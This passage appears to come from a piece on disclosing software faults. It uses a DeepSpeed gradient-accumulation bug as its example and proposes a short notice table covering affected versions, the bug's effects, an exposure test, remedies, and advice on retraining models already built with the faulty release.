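The description of another accumulation fault in DeepSpeed, the one that left the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs, is close to a good model for disclosure. The contributor gave the affected versions and settings, a formula for the size of the error, a setting that avoids it, and a script that tests for it on two GPUs. The script showed that the two GPUs' stored gradients differed by 3.8 per cent just before the update, and that they matched once the fault was corrected. The release notes included only one line about the fault.

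The disclosure left out the version in which the fault began and any advice about finished models. The contributor named 0.18.6 as the earliest version tested. The fault first came to light in that version but may have begun earlier.

A notice for the fault that Limozin corrected could be just as short:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | From the first release with the September 2024 change up to 0.18.9 |
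| Affected settings | ZeRO stage 1 or 2, an offloaded optimiser, and several micro-batches per update |
| Expected effect | Training ignores much of each batch, and the logged gradient norm is too low. In one experiment, the average test score fell by about 5 points |
| Test for exposure | Run one update of at least three micro-batches with offloading on, then off. The gradient norms should match |
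| Remedy for new runs | Install 0.19.0 or later, or keep the optimiser on the GPU |
| Existing models | Updating the software does not repair them. Repeat any run that supports a published comparison or a safety claim. For other models, repeat a small run and compare before deciding |

The notice should also warn against going back to a release from before September 2024, because that would restore the older bug that DeepSpeed's developers were fixing when they introduced this one.

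The advice on existing models is the hardest part to write because the maintainers cannot know what each model is for. A hobbyist's chatbot may not be worth retraining, but a medical assistant that learned when to send people to a doctor during the faulty run probably is, even if its test scores look normal.
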